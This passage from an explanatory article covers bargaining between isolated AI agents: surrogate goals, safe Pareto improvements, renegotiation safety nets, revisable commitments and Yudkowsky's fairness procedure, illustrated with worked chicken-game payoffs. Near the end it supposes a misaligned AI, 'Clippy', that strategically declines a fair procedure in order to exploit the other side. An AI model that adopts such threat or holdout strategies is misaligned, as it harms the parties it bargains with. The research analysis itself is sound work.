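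The threatener will switch only if the new threat is at least as good for it. It loses 2 if it carries out the original threat. If it lost nothing by painting the rock, it would switch, but threats would then be worth making against any target more than 10% likely to yield, instead of 25%. To avoid attracting threats, the target should choose a substitute threat that the threatener would lose almost as much by carrying out. With a loss of 1.9, the threshold falls only to 24.4%.

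But then the threatener has very little reason to switch. If it thinks the target is 50% likely to yield to the original threat, it will threaten the rock only if it thinks the target is at least 49.6% likely to yield to that threat instead. If it even slightly suspects that the target doesn't really care about the rock, it will go back to the original threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) therefore stresses that a surrogate goal has to be credible. An isolated target can't announce or demonstrate its new goal, so the threatener must be able to predict both that the target adopted it and that it is sincere. The target also has to know roughly how much the threatener would lose from each threat.

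The same paper points out that, unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side or require anyone to judge who is in the stronger bargaining position. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that fixes its demands first, knowing that only the surrogate will suffer, has less reason to moderate them.

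### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two parties that would by default go to war over territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Because the odds are the same, the parties can avoid the destruction of war without having to agree on a fair division.

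Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of chicken. If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second 0. The second would never concede, since swerving is always better.

The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving, and to carry out a prearranged plan for each combination. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether both really dare or both swerve, with odds that give each −2 on average. The plan turns every original payoff v into v/2 + 2.5. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the drivers should play it the same way, whatever that is, but each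 outcome is at least as good for both as in the old game.

Two isolated agents can't sign such an agreement or make payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a weaker kind of promise, but isolated agents can't use that either, because it relies on the players being able to detect a breach by watching the game. Each agent can only try to predict how the other is disposed to act.

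DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs come closest to this. Each contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. When two of them interact, each computes the outcome the defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the defaults. In the scheduling example, both rules might turn any clash into a meeting in the third slot, so two rigid programs would get 1 each instead of 0.

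DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate to a particular minimum, the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the chicken game with the two civilisations, this minimum is 2, the payoff from holding back while the other commits. If both civilisations committed but were willing to renegotiate in this way, each would therefore get at least 2 instead of −20.

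This safety net could also tempt them to commit. Suppose each thinks the other is 70% likely to hold back. Without the safety net, committing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 4.1, so both hold back and each gets 5. With it, each expects to get 2 if both commit, which raises the value of committing to 7.6. Both then commit, and each gets only 2. The improvement is safe only if each decides whether to commit as though the safety net weren't there.

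DiGiovanni's agenda calls one version of this condition participation independence, which means that an agent demands as much as it would have if the other had not taken part. A stricter version requires the agent to demand as much as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% with that foreknowledge. Researchers haven't settled which version is necessary.

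Both versions concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The existing proof assumes that each side can check this exactly, which is difficult even for agents that can inspect each other. It also assumes that the players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they commit without seeing each other's commitments. Isolated agents can't observe each other's commitments, but an agent that predicts another's commitment before making its own is effectively moving second.

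The agents must also choose compatible improvements. If one civilisation's rule turns a clash into the third slot and the other's turns it into a coin toss between the first two, the rules don't match and the clash goes ahead. DiGiovanni and colleagues' minimum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made improvements more common and larger, but generally made it harder for the players to agree on which one to use.

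### Commitments that an agent can revise

If hasty commitments cause the trouble, agents might keep their commitments open to revision. DiGiovanni discusses agents that do what a wiser version of their past self would have wanted to commit to. Such an agent could commit early and correct an oversight later. For example, an agent that had adopted the Nash solution without knowing of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could reconsider when it thought of the alternative.

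This doesn't help if the agent had considered everything and still wanted to avoid adjusting to the other's demands. Suppose an agent in the chicken game makes a revisable commitment, which it will withdraw if it finds that the other has committed too. It gets 10 against an agent that holds back, and 5 against another agent with a revisable commitment, because both withdraw. It never does worse than it would by holding back. But an agent that can't withdraw gets 10 against it and leaves it with 2, so each still has a reason to make its commitment permanent if it expects the other's to be revisable. Choosing between a permanent and a revisable commitment is therefore the same game as the original choice between committing and holding back.

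Another proposal is a mandatory waiting period, after which each agent decides whether to confirm or cancel its commitment based on what the others have done. This could work where some authority keeps a register and enforces the delay, but isolated agents have neither a register nor a shared clock. Each would need to know that the other observes the same waiting period, and that neither will secretly bind itself before it ends. Without that knowledge, the agents would race to confirm their commitments instead of racing to make them.

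### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Agents could instead try to agree on a bargaining rule under which the power to harm others doesn't earn a larger share. In Treutlein's game with a harmful act, such a rule would keep both players at 4, even though the second player could choose that act. Treutlein suggests that work on such rules by a writer called Diffractor may help with choosing a baseline. But such a rule settles a dispute only if both sides follow it and agree on which acts count as threats.

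Yudkowsky proposed a procedure, quoted by DiGiovanni, for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists other outcomes it would accept, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent than the one before. The two agents settle on the outcome where their lists meet.

In the example with 100 units, the first agent starts from 50 each, and the second starts from 33.3 for the first and 66.7 for itself. If each step lowers an agent's own share by 2 and the other's by 1, the lists meet when the first gets 16.7 and the second 33.3. That wastes half the units, but a deadlock would leave both with nothing. If the second had started by claiming 70, it would have ended up with less, only 30. Smaller reductions in the other's share waste less. If each step lowers it by only 0.2, the agents get about 31.5 and 48.1.

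Agents in contact can go down their lists one offer at a time, but isolated agents have to calculate where the lists meet, so each needs to know the other's starting point and step size. If the first agent wrongly thought the second would start by claiming 60, it would expect a bargain of 30 and 40, and the two would act on different agreements.

An agent may also refuse to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that the friendly AI would back down in a straightforward confrontation. It expects that if it joins the procedure, the friendly AI will have less to fear from a disagreement and will ask for more, so it stays out. The friendly AI could resolve not to ask for more just because Clippy had joined, but Clippy could rely on this only if it knew what the friendly AI would have demanded otherwise.
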